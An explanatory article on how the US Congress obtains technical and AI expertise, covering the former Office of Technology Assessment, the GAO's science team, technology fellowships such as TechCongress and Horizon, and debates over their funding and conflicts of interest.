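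The Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, which drew on interviews, surveys and focus groups with more than 140 people, concludes that congressional offices receive far more technical information than they can absorb, and that much of it is biased, too dense or unclear about policy. Few aides can sort through it. Only 2 percent of congressional staff have PhDs, and the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016.

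Kornberg and Kinsella give an example of what can go wrong. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras along the border, which never worked properly. Evidence of technical problems had emerged by 2007, but Congress seems to have relied on assurances from Boeing, the company building the fence, which testified that year that it would use "proven technology".

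Congress once had its own office for checking technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Committee leaders requested the office's studies, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them. The office produced about 750 reports. During debate on the Clean Air Act, its staff also supplied modelling that helped committees compare the effects of different provisions.

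The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken on part of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff, which grew to 157 by August 2023. The team writes long assessments, including several on generative AI, and two-page summaries. Offices can also consult it directly. Dodaro (2025), who then ran the GAO, counted more than 90 such consultations in a year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

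### How fellowships work

TechCongress recruits technologists as fellows to advise congressional offices for about a year. It has placed nearly 140 people in Congress since 2015, including 15 in 2026, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Applicants write essays and a policy memo, and those who advance go through several rounds of interviews and reference checks. In its early years TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but it has since accepted journalists, economists and public health researchers too. Many fellows had never worked in government before the fellowship.

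The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a newer programme that also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and both sides must agree to the match. Horizon funds the fellow for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows received a base salary of $105,000. Zwetsloot said that Horizon limits pay to avoid attracting people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

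Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its job advert for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, but many of them went to agencies or think tanks rather than Congress.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which teaches AI policy to mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. Samuel Hammond, who directs the foundation's AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is especially scarce on the right. Aides come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction.

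| | TechCongress | Horizon | Foundation for American Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Technologists, many new to government | Experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies | Mid-career staff |
| Where they work | Congress | Congress, federal agencies and think tanks | The jobs they already hold |
| What they get | A placement of about a year | Training, then one or two years of funding | Training in AI policy |

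Existing staff already know the office and will still be there when a training course ends. Training them also avoids the awkwardness of an outside group paying someone's salary. But a course cannot give an aide the knowledge of someone who has spent years building AI systems, and whoever designs it can still influence what aides learn. The foundation also co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

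Fellows' work varies widely. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists ten of the 2026 fellows in members' personal offices and five on committee staff. Nine of the fifteen job descriptions mention AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's fellow works on data centres and AI regulation, among other subjects. Representative Matt Van Epps's fellow covers science, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. A House office may recruit a technical specialist but use them as a generalist.

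When the term ends, the office can hire the fellow. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* names five 2025 fellows who took permanent jobs in Congress. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, and another works on technology export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They brought the number of fellows who have taken such jobs to 35 of 130, or about 27 percent. TechCongress does not say how long the 35 stayed. Their length of stay matters because the programme is meant to build lasting expertise, and Crosson and colleagues found that experienced aides help some members get more done.

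### What fellows do for their offices

TechCongress invited an outside evaluator to study its first three classes. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior aides who had supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. He asked the fellows which tools they had used to influence policy:

- Seven had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies.
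- Six had helped with hearings.
- Five had used meetings with visitors to the office.
- Two had worked on bills, and one on amendments.

Letters are quick to write and easy to learn to write, while a bill can take far longer than a one-year fellowship. A fellow who worked on amendments chose bills that already had a decent chance of passing. When another fellow thought an office's planned technology bill was misguided, they called the office and sometimes talked it out of the bill.

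Fellows seem to have been most useful when lobbyists and other visitors made technical claims that ordinary aides could not check. The Belfer Center's contributors also valued fellows as "reality checkers". Some became useful quickly. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. But another admitted that they had probably created more work for the office at first than they saved.

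One of the fellows with the most policy experience attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist", because activists know how to break a problem into steps that an office can take. Another fellow became more cautious about advising on technologies outside his own field after clashing with two other fellows, past and present, over a subject he knew well and they did not.

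The evaluation is more useful as a description of the job than as a test of whether fellowships work. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, and he put suggestions for improving TechCongress in a separate confidential report. The fellows and their supervisors had reasons to speak well of the programme, and the evaluation did not compare their offices with similar ones that had no fellow. Two fellows had by then become permanent staff in the offices of Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz. That is better evidence than praise in an interview, because the offices chose to spend their own money.

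Tracing a particular bill to a fellow is even harder. One fellow told Shorr that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", so an aide who does the job well leaves little public evidence of it.

The GAIN AI Act shows the difficulty. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025 to give American buyers of advanced AI chips priority over foreign ones. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. While the fellow was there, the office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. The Senate added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

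The fellow may have written the bill, advised on it or had nothing to do with it. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked. Many Republicans who are hawkish on China already wanted tighter chip controls, so Banks might well have introduced a similar bill without the fellow. This evidence shows only that the fellow worked in an office that produced an AI bill.

A technical fellow's placement in a congressional office doesn't show that the fellow worked on the office's AI legislation. Representative Lori Trahan's office hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2026, the year she and Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, but TechCongress lists the fellow's subject as consumer protection, with a focus on privacy.

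### The conflict-of-interest objection

Horizon began with about $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Open Philanthropy was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. In October 2023, outlets including Fortune (2023) covered Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows in Congress.

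Good Ventures, another of the couple's philanthropic organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Examiner. The largest donors listed for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, are National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage money for other donors, so the filings do not identify the original donors.

Technology companies have paid for fellows too. In December 2023, Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reported that five AI companies, including Microsoft and Google, had supported an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that sent six researchers to Senate offices while Congress was considering how to regulate AI.

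Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress to write rules for itself, and called that "a conflict of interest".

Stretton's description fits company-funded fellows better than Horizon. A company that pays for a fellow may want weaker rules because they would save it money. Horizon's early funders mostly wanted stronger safeguards, although Open Philanthropy also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But his underlying objection applies to both kinds of funder, because a private group that cares about a law can pay the salary of someone helping to write it, and voters may never find out.

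A subtler concern is that Open Philanthropy's network pays too much attention to long-term dangers and too little to harm AI is already causing. A fellow could shift an office's attention toward long-term dangers by suggesting which experts to call, without supporting any particular bill.

Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their views and lets the host direct each fellow's work. Zwetsloot said Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published criticism of effective altruists' more apocalyptic claims about AI.

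This is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders, but a less convincing one to the concern that donors influence who becomes a fellow. A foundation that worries about AI catastrophe does not need to instruct anyone if a programme it funds mostly attracts people who share that worry. Members of Congress are the main safeguard, since they choose their fellows and can ignore their advice. But the offices that most need a fellow are also the least able to tell when technical advice is slanted.

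Congressional ethics rules are better suited to stopping a sponsor from profiting from a fellowship than to dealing with a foundation that wants a certain kind of AI policy and would make no money from it. House guidance allows offices to host fellows with outside funding if the programme mainly educates the fellow and does not give special interests an undue advantage. Senate fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the same code of conduct as employees.

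### Hiring experts directly

Kosar thinks technology fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress depends on private money for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot largely agrees. He told the Chronicle that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that government should have the expertise permanently.

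Congress could afford more in-house technical expertise. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The GAO, by comparison, has asked for $860 million for 2027. Putting one technologist in each of the 535 members' offices, at Horizon's 2023 base salary, would cost about $56 million a year before benefits.

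A congressional technology office could study a subject in depth and give both parties the same findings. Staffers of both parties already trust Congress's nonpartisan agencies, and Kornberg and Kinsella report that even the most ideological aides trust them twice as much as outside groups on their own side. But the office would be slow and could not sit in on a negotiation to tell a senator which compromise makes technical sense. A technologist on the senator's staff could do that, but would work for one politician and usually keep the advice private.

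Public funding would remove the donors, but it would leave the experts dependent on Congress's goodwill. In 2025 House lawmakers tried to cut the GAO's funding nearly in half, according to ArcaMax. The attempt failed, but the Center for Study of Responsive Law warned in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* that such a cut could eliminate the agency's technology assessments, and it argued for reviving the old technology office. The GAO is shrinking anyway. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told senators that even with the funding increase it requested, the agency's workforce would be 10.2 percent smaller than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

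Technologists spread across members' offices would be harder to eliminate in a single vote. But each member would have to decide that a technologist was worth more than another press aide or caseworker. Members have little reason to ask for the money to hire both, since some voters think Congress is already overstaffed.
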